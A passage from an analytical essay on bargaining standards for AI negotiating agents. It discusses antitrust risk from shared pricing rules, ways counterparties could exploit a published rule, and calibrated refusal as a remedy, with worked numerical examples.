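Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices. Torges notes that the law may restrict both mergers and looser coordination between commercial developers, and lists its exact limits as a question for future research. A joint agent is a more obvious risk, because two rival sellers would no longer compete on price if it set prices for both.

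Even a rule that looks fair could have this effect. Suppose a product costs every seller 30 to make and is worth 60 to a buyer. A standard that divides the gains from each sale equally sets the price at 45. Competition between several sellers should push the price well below that. But if every seller's agent insists on 45 because of the standard, buyers lose the benefit of competition, even though the sellers have never discussed a price.

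The outcome changes if the rule takes the buyer's alternatives into account. Suppose another seller offers the product for 35. The buyer's disagreement point is then a gain of 25, and only 5 remains to divide with the new seller, so an equal split sets the price at 32.5. The other seller can respond with an even lower offer, and the price moves towards 30.

Developers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting a standard to the parties to a deal, leaving prices and costs out of it, and requiring agents to count genuine competing offers. They could also publish the standard and ask a competition authority to review it. These steps wouldn't settle every case, because two firms may be partners in one deal and rivals in another, as when competing manufacturers share a supplier. A procedure that helps them avoid a costly dispute could also reduce competition between them.

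### Exploiting a known rule

Others can exploit an agent that follows a published rule because they can predict what it will do. Under the utilitarian rule, for example, they can exaggerate their payoffs. The agreed units and shared evidence in the patent procedure make exaggeration harder, but a firm could still exaggerate private facts such as its costs.

A firm could also ignore the standard. If the standard for the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game is a shared coin toss, A averages 3 by following it. But A gets 4 by insisting on Bach if B's agent is flexible enough to give way.

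Yudkowsky's calibrated refusal suggests a remedy. If B's agent refuses to give way with probability x, A gets 4(1 − x) on average by insisting on Bach, which is less than 3 if x is above one quarter. The standard could therefore require agents to follow the coin toss with partners that accept it, and to refuse to give way to others a little more than a quarter of the time. An agent would need to recognise which partners accept the standard, and a verified identity with a record of past conduct could help.

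Refusing a partner that insists on Bach lowers B's payoff to about 0.75 on average, from the 1 it would get by always giving way. Refusal also works only if enough agents adopt it. If half of A's partners follow the standard and the rest always give way, the followers have to refuse more than half the time to make insisting unprofitable. If a quarter or fewer follow it, even constant refusal isn't enough. The first adopters would then get lower payoffs without making insisting unprofitable, so developers have a reason to adopt such a rule together.
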